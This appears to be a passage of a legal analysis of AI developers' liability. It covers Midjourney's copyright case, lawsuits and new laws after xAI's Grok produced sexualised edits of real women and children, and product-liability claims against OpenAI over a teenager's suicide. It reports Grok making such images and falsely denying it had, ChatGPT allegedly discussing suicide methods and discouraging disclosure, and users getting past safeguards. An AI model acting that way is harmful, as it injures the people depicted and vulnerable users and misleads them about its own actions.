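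In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged affirmative encouragement. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that the company also denied having displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it.

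The studios replied in August that Midjourney had misread *Cox*, which they said allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They called their complaints "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent. They also said the motion did not address vicarious infringement (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). That claim could continue even if the judge found no intent.

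Midjourney filed its reply on 25 August. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney accused the studios of combining conclusions, unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties, and argued that none of these amounted to the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires. The Court had used those words in *Hikma* seven weeks before the motion.

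No decision on the motion has been reported. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright cases, listed it as still pending before Judge Kronstadt in mid-October. At the end of September, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over copies of all the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with its video model's training data and the captions. Captions naming Elsa or Shrek would help show what Midjourney copied and what it knew, but after *Cox* they would not be enough to show that it wanted customers to infringe.

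Midjourney's position is stronger than MiniMax's if it ran nothing like the Spider-Man tutorial. Still, the judge has to accept the studios' factual allegations for now, and a company that displays pictures of other people's characters to win customers has done more than Cox did. The dispute is over how specific that display has to be. A gallery may advertise only that the service draws well, and some visitors will want original images, but including Elsa shows visitors that they can generate her too.

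### Where the usage policies came in

Written bans on infringement had less influence on these cases than one might expect. In its answer to the studios' complaint, described in Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025), Midjourney cited terms of service that prohibit users from infringing "the intellectual property rights of others". The company also said that it could not tell which users were infringing, since people can have legitimate reasons to make pictures of popular characters, and that the studios should have sent takedown notices with links to particular images.

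Those were sensible answers to a claim based on knowledge. After *Cox*, the ban is consistent with Midjourney's denial that it encouraged anyone to infringe, but the company needs it only if the studios have some evidence of encouragement. If they do, a court will have to weigh the ban against the pictures Midjourney chose to display. The published summaries of the July motion mention the lack of encouragement but not the terms.

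NVIDIA argued that it had trained one of the disputed models, Megatron 345M, on parts of The Pile that did not include the pirated books, and asked Judge Tigar to accept information on its website as proof. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As identifies that information as the model card. Tigar declined, because a document does not become reliable merely by appearing on a public website. A developer may still use its model card as evidence later in a case, but cannot count on it to end the case at the start.

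Outside AI, one judge has treated a company's efforts against infringement as important even after *Cox*. Photographer Michael Grecco's company alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices about his pictures. Six days after the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, a California court let the suit continue. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The firm infers that a company with an active compliance programme is in a safer position than one that does nothing. That advice is prudent, but the ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statements that neither knowledge nor inaction is enough for liability. If other judges follow the ruling, an AI developer will have good reason to enforce its ban on infringement, and the written ban alone will not help much.

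In the MiniMax case, each side has used Hailuo's terms against the other. The studios quoted a clause on where lawsuits must take place to argue that MiniMax had agreed to face American courts, but Loeb & Loeb report that the judge found a sufficient connection in a trademark application instead. After losing its motion, Nanonoble countersued. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Nanonoble claims that the studios broke the terms of use by generating the infringing examples for their complaint, and that the terms require the studios to cover Nanonoble's losses if it loses the case. The studios could reply that MiniMax had been inviting the public to type the same sort of request.

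## Grok's sexualised image editing and the laws that followed

The people suing over Grok have much more to quote than the studios suing MiniMax, who built their case on a handful of advertisements. Grok's developer, xAI, banned sexual images of real people while its owner, Elon Musk, joked about them in public. Grok is a general-purpose model that people use as a chatbot and an image generator, both in its own app and inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it bought X in 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it, but most of the court papers use the old name. Around the New Year, people used Grok to alter photographs of strangers, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses.

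### From Christmas Eve to 15 January

Paying subscribers to X could already tag Grok's account in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and the account would post the result as a reply. On 24 December 2025 xAI opened this feature to everyone on X, according to *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a class action that a South Carolina woman filed in a California federal court in January. She alleges that she posted a fully clothed picture of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok's account had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it.

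By then such requests were a craze. On 31 December Musk had asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini. The plaintiffs in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a second California class action, say that on 1 January a member of xAI's technical staff replied to a user who had warned that Grok was altering photographs of children. On 2 January Musk replied "Poor Grok", with a laughing emoji, to people discussing the pictures. A coalition of consumer groups, which had first complained about Grok's image generator the previous August, called for law enforcers to act on 5 January in the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

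On 8 January xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. A week later it announced that, in certain places, Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The South Carolina woman says those places included Britain but not the United States. *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a suit under the city's consumer protection law, cites a Washington Post report that the separate Grok app was still undressing women in images on the day of the announcement.

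Two organisations estimated how many sexualised images Grok had produced. The New York Times found that Grok had posted about 4.4 million images on X in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, probably sexualised women. The newspaper called its method conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, examined a random sample of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million sexualised someone, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The Center's figure is higher partly because it covered two more days and included men and children. Neither estimate covers how many of the people pictured had consented, although it seems unlikely that many had.

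The plaintiffs are loose with the numbers in places. Baltimore writes that the 3 million came in the eleven days after Musk's bikini post, but the Center's count began two days before it. Another New York Times figure gives the city better evidence of Musk's influence. People used Grok to make about 300,000 images in total in the nine days before his post and nearly 600,000 a day afterwards. The feature had already been free for a week when he posted, so free access alone does not explain the jump, though a craze that was already spreading might have grown without him.

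The South Carolina woman says that requests "did not slow down" once xAI began to charge. She cites an estimate of 1,500 altered images an hour on 9 January. Baltimore cites a rate of 6,700 an hour, from an analysis two days earlier. If the two estimates measured the same thing, the rate fell by more than three-quarters around the time the paywall began, but was still tens of thousands of images a day.

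### What xAI and Musk had published

xAI calls its usage policy an acceptable use policy. The version in force since January 2025 prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", the sexualisation of children and violations of privacy. X had rules of its own, which allowed only consensual adult nudity and claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, had made the same claim to a Senate committee in 2024, and she specified that it applied to computer-generated images.

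The marketing had a different tone. When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In July 2025 an employee posted a video of a nearly nude woman and wrote that Grok Imagine, the new image and video generator, had "a spicy mode that can do nudity". That month a senior colleague wrote that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. When someone expressed surprise that xAI did safety at all, the colleague replied, "working on it". Grok Imagine came out on 4 August. The next day, a reporter at The Verge wrote that it had made topless videos of Taylor Swift, although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

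A week after the launch, Musk defended spicy mode by referring to the contest between VHS and Betamax. The plaintiffs in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* think he meant that VHS won because more pornography was available on it. If so, he was pointing to the commercial value of sexual content. Betamax was also the recorder in the case that brought the staple-article rule into American copyright law.

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and in November 2025 it posted a set containing the instruction to "assume good intent". The model should not make "worst-case assumptions without evidence", and the words "teenage" and "girl" did not "necessarily imply underage". It was also not to enforce any further content policies. The South Carolina woman quotes a prompt for a later version, which told the model that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless its instructions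 specified otherwise. A separate safety prompt did forbid child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions. According to her, it gave no instruction against making sexual deepfakes of women. (A deepfake is a realistic fake image or recording of a real person.)

On 14 January, after two weeks of criticism, Musk posted his understanding of the rule. With the adult content setting on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in American R-rated films. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the post.

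Most of these texts contradict each other less than they first seem to, because a company can consistently sell erotic pictures of invented adults and ban sexual pictures of real ones. Almost everything above fits that position, but the product did not. In December xAI gave everyone on X a feature that edited photographs of real people, with too few safeguards to stop it from making the kind of pictures the policy allowed only of invented adults.

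Musk's bikini picture is harder to treat as encouragement. It showed a real person, but he had consented, and it did not ask anyone to undress a stranger. Baltimore calls the post "marketing and promotion" for the feature that others were abusing. Under the standard in *Hikma*, the city would have to show that the encouragement was clear to its audience, and it can argue that everyone on X that week knew what the joke referred to. Even so, the posts are better evidence that Musk knew about the craze and found it funny than that he wanted women to suffer from it. In copyright law after *Cox*, knowledge and indifference would not have been enough for liability.

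The switch to a paid feature is ambiguous for a similar reason. Users who asked for an edit got the message "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers" and a link to the purchase page. Baltimore describes this as turning an abused feature into a premium one. But paying customers have usually given a name and a card number, which makes abuse easier to trace and probably less common, so the change may have been meant to reduce abuse. That explanation would be stronger if xAI had also blocked the edits, since a company that wants to catch abusers doesn't need to keep serving them.

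Grok generated some of the statements that the plaintiffs quote. Baltimore says the companies "admitted" to lapses in their safeguards through posts on Grok's account, but the model writes that account's replies, and one of the posts Baltimore quotes ends with a stray count of its own characters. When the South Carolina woman complained to Grok about her picture, it generated replies denying that it had made the picture or could edit images at all. A chatbot's output about its maker's conduct is therefore poor evidence of what the maker knew. The reply of 1 January is much better evidence because a staff member wrote it.

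### How the plaintiffs use the texts

The South Carolina woman's first claim is design defect, so she does not have to prove what xAI wanted. She says xAI did not use, or did not properly use, protections that other developers use. These include removing sexual material from the training data, paying outsiders to try to break the safeguards before release, filtering users' requests, and checking each finished picture with software before anyone sees it. In this claim, the system prompt is part of the design, and the spicy branding helps to show that xAI knew its rivals were stricter and treated the difference as a selling point.

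She reads too much into the prompt when she concludes that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make any adult sexual content a user requests. The sentence she quotes does not mention real people, and xAI may be able to show that it applied to written replies and not image edits. Her stronger point is that the prompt contained no instruction to leave photographs of real women alone. That omission would prove almost nothing in an inducement case, but in a design case the plaintiff has to prove that a safeguard was missing.

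She also claims that xAI used her likeness to sell its service, and this claim depends on the paywall. She describes the two weeks of free access as a "free trial" that drew people towards a subscription. The free access may have had that effect, but she will need documents or testimony to show that anyone at xAI planned it.

In the second class action, three girls from Tennessee, two of them still minors, rely partly on federal laws that let victims of child sexual abuse images sue anyone who knowingly produces, distributes or possesses them. The girls cite xAI's texts as evidence that it knew. They argue that no developer can let a model make sexual images of adults and reliably stop it from making them of children, and that xAI knew this when it introduced spicy mode. The line about "teenage" and "girl" supports them to some extent, because whoever wrote it had plainly thought about requests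 containing those words. But it could also be innocent, since some teenagers are adults and many people call grown women girls. Giving the user the benefit of the doubt might be reasonable in a written conversation, but a developer whose model makes realistic nude pictures has a much stronger reason to refuse when the age is unclear.

The girls have a more serious difficulty with causation. They allege that a man known to one of them made the pictures with another company's app, which ran on Grok under licence. If so, he may never have seen spicy mode or any of xAI's advertising. The first plaintiff learned of the pictures on about 6 December 2025, several weeks before Musk's bikini post. Musk's posts therefore cannot have encouraged the man, though they may show how xAI's leadership regarded the problem. The licensing announcement that the girls cite dates from 28 January 2026, so they will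 also have to prove that xAI had earlier deals.

Baltimore sued in March 2026, and the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the states accuse Musk's businesses of harming consumers by avoiding safeguards. All three governments use consumer protection law, and they reverse the usual role of a usage policy by treating the bans on non-consensual images as assurances to the public. They argue that these assurances were false because Grok itself was making and publishing such images. The Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, accuses the companies of "falsely promoting the safety" of X and Grok.

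A strict ban helps a developer accused of wanting the misuse, but in a deception case the ban can be the deceptive statement, and the stricter it is, the further the product falls short of it. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each willful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, according to Popular AI. Oregon also claims, without relying on any written statement, that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unconscionable trade practice.

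xAI has a fair answer to part of this. A rule that users may not make pornographic likenesses is an instruction to users, and few people would read it as a guarantee that the software cannot make them. Yaccarino's testimony is more promising for the plaintiffs, because she described what X itself was doing about exploitation. One of Baltimore's best quotations may not count at all. The city attributes to the companies a web page which stated that Spicy Mode "does not support uploading photos of real people". That would be a damaging promise if xAI had made it, but the site that carried the page appears not to belong to xAI.

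X's safety team replied to the states on the day they sued. It said that X and Grok prohibit these images and that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. Whether the company or its users created the images matters for Section 230 as well as for blame, because the section doesn't protect content that a company creates. The plaintiffs therefore stress how little the users typed. Baltimore alleges that Grok needed only "limited prompts" and was the creator of the pictures. xAI holds the records of what people asked for, which should settle much of this dispute.

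### Where the suits stand

No court is reported to have decided any of the American cases on the merits, so the plaintiffs' claims about xAI's purposes are still allegations. The South Carolina woman's suit has gone furthest. Three more plaintiffs have joined it, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In late September, Judge Casey Pitts refused xAI's requests to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The plaintiff in another proposed class action alleges that xAI fed Grok's abusive images back into its training (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

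Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January. She alleges that Grok made and posted nude pictures of her, some of them from photographs taken when she was a child. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reports that the judge refused her an emergency order but told xAI to explain why he should not grant one. Since then the two sides have mostly fought over where to hold the case. In June a judge upheld xAI's choice of a Texas court, and in July the court declined to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked an appeals court to stop it (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

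In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has also brought a claim. Section 230 is American law, so the companies cannot use it against her. The Amsterdam District Court is the only court known to have ordered Grok to stop. On 26 March it prohibited Grok from generating non-consensual nude images, with daily fines for non-compliance, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land.

### xAI's terms in court

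xAI has used its terms of service against victims as well as against users. X's terms require people to sue in particular courts in Texas. Goldman, the law professor whose blog covered the *Cox* litigation, told KQED that this was "judge shopping", since the company has its headquarters in another part of the state. The clause affects victims who happen to have accounts on X. In the San José case, xAI argued that three of the four plaintiffs had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about updated terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up pages, and that one man had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later versions. The company does not allege that the fourth plaintiff had an account on X. Her father allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, and like the retired teacher she had agreed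 to nothing.

*Skaggs v. X.AI*, a case unrelated to the images, shows that a court may decline to enforce such terms. Austin Skaggs sued in May 2026, alleging that xAI had passed on private information that he and others typed into Grok. xAI asked to move the case to Texas under two versions of its terms. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August because neither the sign-up page nor the chat page had given Skaggs "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms. PPC Land describes the pages in detail.

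The sign-up page had a black background and four buttons for creating an account with X, an email address, Apple or Google. Below the buttons were a line for people who already had accounts, an empty space and, at the very bottom, a grey sentence with a white link, saying that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. xAI called this "a prominent banner", and Freeman replied that calling it one "does not make it so". She thought a person would pick a button and have no reason to read further down. Google's logo, the only colourful thing on the page, drew the eye away from the notice.

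On the chat page, a similar notice said that anyone who messaged Grok agreed to the terms. xAI told the court that this notice was directly beneath the box where people type. The judge called that "patently untrue", since the box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom. The links in the notice were not underlined.

xAI did win one point. Freeman accepted that someone who creates an optional account and uses it for months should expect some terms to apply. But expecting terms is not the same as seeing them. She distinguished St. Clair's case, where the plaintiff had conceded that she had seen the terms. The ruling concerns one man and two screens, and Freeman wrote that even small differences in design can change the result. A box that users had to tick would have avoided the whole dispute.

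An acceptable use policy also binds customers only by contract, so a developer that could not enforce its choice of court against Skaggs might be unable to enforce its policy against a user who signed up on the same page. The policy could still be evidence of what the developer wanted, because inducement doesn't depend on whether the user agreed to anything. But it would be weaker evidence if the developer had put the ban behind a grey link that a judge thought nobody would notice.

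xAI has also gone after a user directly. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. The suit is some evidence that the company now enforces its rules, and it fits the argument that the wrongdoers are the people who type the requests. It came six months after the craze and while xAI was itself a defendant, so a jury might give it little weight as a sign of what the company wanted in December. It also shows that xAI can identify at least some of the people responsible, which invites the question of how early it could have done so.

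### Minnesota's ban on the result

Most laws on intimate deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares the picture. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 does this for publication, and also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. After the Grok episode, legislators turned to regulating the tools. They could define a forbidden tool by its purpose, by what it can produce, or by the safeguards it lacks. The choice largely determines whether a general-purpose model is forbidden, but it matters little for an app called something like "Undress Her", which any of these definitions would cover.

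Minnesota's law, enacted on 7 May 2026 with 197 votes in favour and one against, bans the use, advertisement and dissemination of technology that lets users create realistic nude pictures of people without their consent, according to MPR News (2026). The state can seek $500,000 for each violation (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). Since the ban covers what a service allows its users to do, a developer gains nothing by saying that its model is for something else. The acceptable use policy, the system prompt and Musk's distinction between real and imaginary people would not matter if Grok still produced the picture.

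xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and that it makes providers responsible for their users' images even when safeguards are in place. It also says that the law reaches some consensual pictures, as eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports. Fortune (2026) adds the objection that the definition of "intimate part" covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public. The company told the court that it already polices its users.

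The complaint about safeguards is serious. No filter catches everything, and a company that blocked 9,999 of 10,000 attempts would still break a rule based only on results. The state replies, in effect, that the company can switch the function off. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office wrote in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that legislatures are "not powerless to stop the tools" behind the images.

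In *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota first refused an emergency order against the law. He noted that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the law was signed and only three days before it took effect. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He added that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. MPR News (2026) reported that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional and called the issues "complex".

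A federal appeals court has since sided with xAI and put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. By the time Frank ruled, however, xAI had already modified Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota. In January, it had responded to a worldwide scandal by adding a paywall and making a change that, according to the plaintiffs, did not apply in the United States.

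### Purpose and safeguards in Europe

The European Union has added a ban to its AI Act, applying from 2 December 2026, on systems offered for the purpose of making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems offered without reasonable measures to prevent such output. A developer of a general-purpose model will rarely break the first part, since it can truthfully say that its model is for other things. The second part applies whatever the developer says its model is for. It also gives developers that take reasonable measures a defence, which xAI says it lacks in Minnesota, so a company with good filters that occasionally fail should be safe.

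The hardest word to interpret is "reasonable". A usage policy alone is unlikely to qualify, because it only prohibits requests that the software will still carry out. Regulators are likely to start with the industry practices listed in the California suits, such as filtering requests and checking finished pictures.

The United Kingdom's offence is the narrowest, covering people who make or supply tools designed to produce intimate images of others without consent. A separate offence, in force since February 2026, covers anyone who creates or requests such an image of an adult. A general-purpose model would normally fall outside the tool offence, however many such images its users made. Prosecutors could try to treat one part of the model as a separate tool, as Judge Tigar did with NVIDIA's scripts, but that argument would be awkward for a mode that its developer describes as meant for imaginary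 adults.

If all these laws had been in force in January, the outcome would probably have been different under each. In a British prosecution over the tool, the acceptable use policy would be good evidence for xAI, and the dispute would be over what spicy mode and the edit feature were designed to do. Under the EU ban, the main question would be whether xAI's protections were reasonable when it opened editing to everyone on 24 December, and Musk's jokes would hardly matter. In Minnesota, a single realistic picture of a real woman, made without her consent, could be enough for liability.

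A rule as strict as Minnesota's would be very hard to apply to the retired teacher's case. A letter from a bank is the same text whether a bank or a fraudster asks for it, so a ban on any model that can write one would ban every general-purpose model. Nude pictures of real people have far fewer honest uses, which is why a legislature can consider banning the result. Even then, a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a cautious developer will refuse some adults who ask for pictures of themselves.

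## Suits over chatbots after suicides and violence

Minnesota had to pass a new law to make developers liable for what their image tools produce, but families who blame a chatbot for a death mostly sue under product liability law, which American judges have developed since the 1960s. Product liability makes a company pay for injuries that its defective product causes, and in its strict form the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness or intent. A developer's published texts can still be evidence of which dangers it foresaw and which safeguards it already knew how to build.

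### When a design is defective

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own plans, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect when the plans themselves make every copy dangerous. Courts use two tests for a design defect.

The consumer-expectation test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Since 1994, California's Supreme Court has limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Anyone can judge a ladder that folds under a person of normal weight, but few people know how a car's frame should behave in a collision at a particular angle.

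The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Under Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". Jurors consider how likely and serious the injuries are, what the alternative would cost, and how much less useful it would make the product. A car that could not exceed 20 miles an hour would save lives, but that does not make every faster car defective.

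Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, the plaintiff has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California is more favorable to plaintiffs, who can use either the consumer-expectation test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt section 2(b) in 2015 and kept the consumer-expectation test.

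Both tests cover foreseeable misuse as well as the uses a maker intends. In 1980 a federal appeals court held Ford liable after a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles an hour and a tyre failed. The tyres were safe only up to 85. Ford had marketed the car's power, so the judges thought it should have expected such speeds and given a better warning, whether or not it wanted customers to drive that fast.

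In California, misuse excuses a company completely only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Lesser misuse counts as comparative fault, which reduces the damages. If a jury finds the user 30% responsible, the company pays 30% less.

Under the Restatement, a company that can remove a risk through a reasonable design change must do so, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. People overlook warnings, forget them or grow careless. A ban in a usage policy is usually weaker than a warning, because it prohibits certain uses without explaining how the product might harm the user.

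### The Raine complaint and the Model Spec

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the family in October, alleges that he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts for months. It also alleges that the chatbot discussed methods with him, discouraged him from alerting his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

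Much of the complaint concerns the Model Spec, a document in which OpenAI publishes the rules its models should follow in conversation. The Spec states the models' intended use in unusual detail, and the complaint quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI wrote it to show "how we intend for the model to behave".

The lawyers compare three versions of OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour. The July 2022 version listed self-harm as content ChatGPT should refuse, with "I can't answer that" as a sample reply. The first Model Spec replaced it on 8 May 2024, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Under the Spec's mental health guidance, the model was to let users "feel heard and understood", suggest that they look for help, and not "change or quit the conversation". A revision on 12 February 2025 left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it in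 a section called "Take extra care in risky situations".

The family uses this history to argue, under the risk-utility test, that OpenAI had a safer design, used it for almost two years and dropped it to keep people talking. ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted material, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make it refuse. They add that the rules required the model to "assume best intentions", which made a user in danger harder to recognise.

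The complaint overstates the oldest rule in claiming that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide. The guidelines it reproduces cover content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", and a teenager who describes his despair is not asking for any of that. They also include the instruction "you should still take on a task", which suggests that OpenAI wrote them for the people preparing sample answers. The 2024 change has a reasonable explanation too, since a flat refusal could leave a person in crisis feeling more alone. That explanation might defeat a claim of bad intent in a copyright case, but in a design case a jury would weigh it as a benefit against the danger.

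A harder problem for the family is that the Model Spec still said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If the replies were as the complaint describes, they broke OpenAI's published rules. The family answers that an instruction never to leave the conversation defeats an instruction not to help with self-harm, particularly in a long conversation. OpenAI partly conceded the point about length on the day the parents sued, when it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

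The complaint also cites test scores that OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o passed every test for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lower score is probably the family's best evidence of a defect, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the Model Spec. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive, since OpenAI published it four months after his death.

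The family's other strong evidence is that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI took no action in response. OpenAI had already built the detector, so the alternative design would have been to act on its results by ending the conversation or directing him to a person. OpenAI could reply that false alarms would cut off many people who were in no danger, or who needed to talk.

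The complaint's figures on his usage are weaker evidence. He spent under an hour a day on ChatGPT in December 2024 and nearly four hours by March, and the lawyers attribute the rise to the February revision. But his condition was worsening over the same months, and the date on a published document doesn't show when the model's behaviour changed.

If the replies broke the Model Spec, the family might also have claimed a manufacturing defect, arguing that the product departed from its maker's plans. Under that claim, the court would not weigh the product's benefits. A court might well reject it, because the model Adam used was the one OpenAI meant to release, and people don't expect a language model to follow every rule in every reply.

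Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the October amendment also changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The family can prove a defect without proving intent, but in California it must show malice, oppression or fraud to get punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. A company that consciously disregards people's safety can meet that standard, and the family alleges in its complaint that the revisions were deliberate steps away from a safer rule.

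California's evidence rules also help the family. Unlike the federal rules, they have allowed later repairs as evidence in strict product liability cases since 1974. The parents can therefore cite the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after they sued as evidence that such controls were feasible.

### Breach of the terms as a defence

In its answer to the complaint on 25 November 2025, OpenAI attributed Adam's death, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Euronews, 2025). OpenAI argued that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or got around its safeguards. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also cited a ban on seeking advice about self-harm and a clause against relying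 on the output as a sole source of truth.

The company also disputed causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Particle News' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that OpenAI filed the complete transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the complaint's quotations or OpenAI's count represents the conversations more fairly.

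The breach of the terms could help OpenAI in three ways. If Adam disguised his purpose to get past a refusal, a jury might blame the disguise rather than the design for what followed. It might also find him partly at fault, though it would have to judge him by what is reasonable for someone his age. And if he ignored repeated advice to seek help, his parents will find it harder to prove that one more safeguard would have saved him. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ends other people's responsibility, so the parents would have to fit an exception.

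But the same terms make it hard for OpenAI to claim "unforeseeable use", because a company that bans the use of its chatbot for self-harm has thought about people using it that way. OpenAI can answer that it foresaw the subject but not that a user would defeat its safeguards. The Model Spec weakens even that answer. Its writers expected users to break the rule, since they included instructions for how the model should discuss suicide with people whom the terms barred from asking ChatGPT for advice on it.

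Carrier Management (2025) quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that OpenAI blames Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The charge is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, since its published rules prohibited the worst of the alleged replies. It is fairer about the 377 flags, because when the software detects users breaking a ban but doesn't enforce it, the ban looks like a substitute for a safeguard.

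The remaining clauses are even weaker. California lets minors cancel most contracts, so the terms may not bind a 16-year-old. The parental-consent rule depended on an adult who may never have seen it. The clause about relying on output concerns accuracy, but the family does not claim that the chatbot got its facts wrong.

### Where the California cases stand

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave out dangerous information, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese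 Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases by 1 December. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a character like his was bound to suffer. No ruling on whether ChatGPT is defective has been reported, nor has a trial date for the Raines' suit.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida's in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, much as Virginia and Oregon accuse Musk's companies of doing with Grok. The states suing OpenAI also cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Those ratings could hurt OpenAI in the Raine case too, because a company that rates its product as suitable for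 13-year-olds can foresee that a 16-year-old will use it. The Florida Attorney General wants Altman held personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

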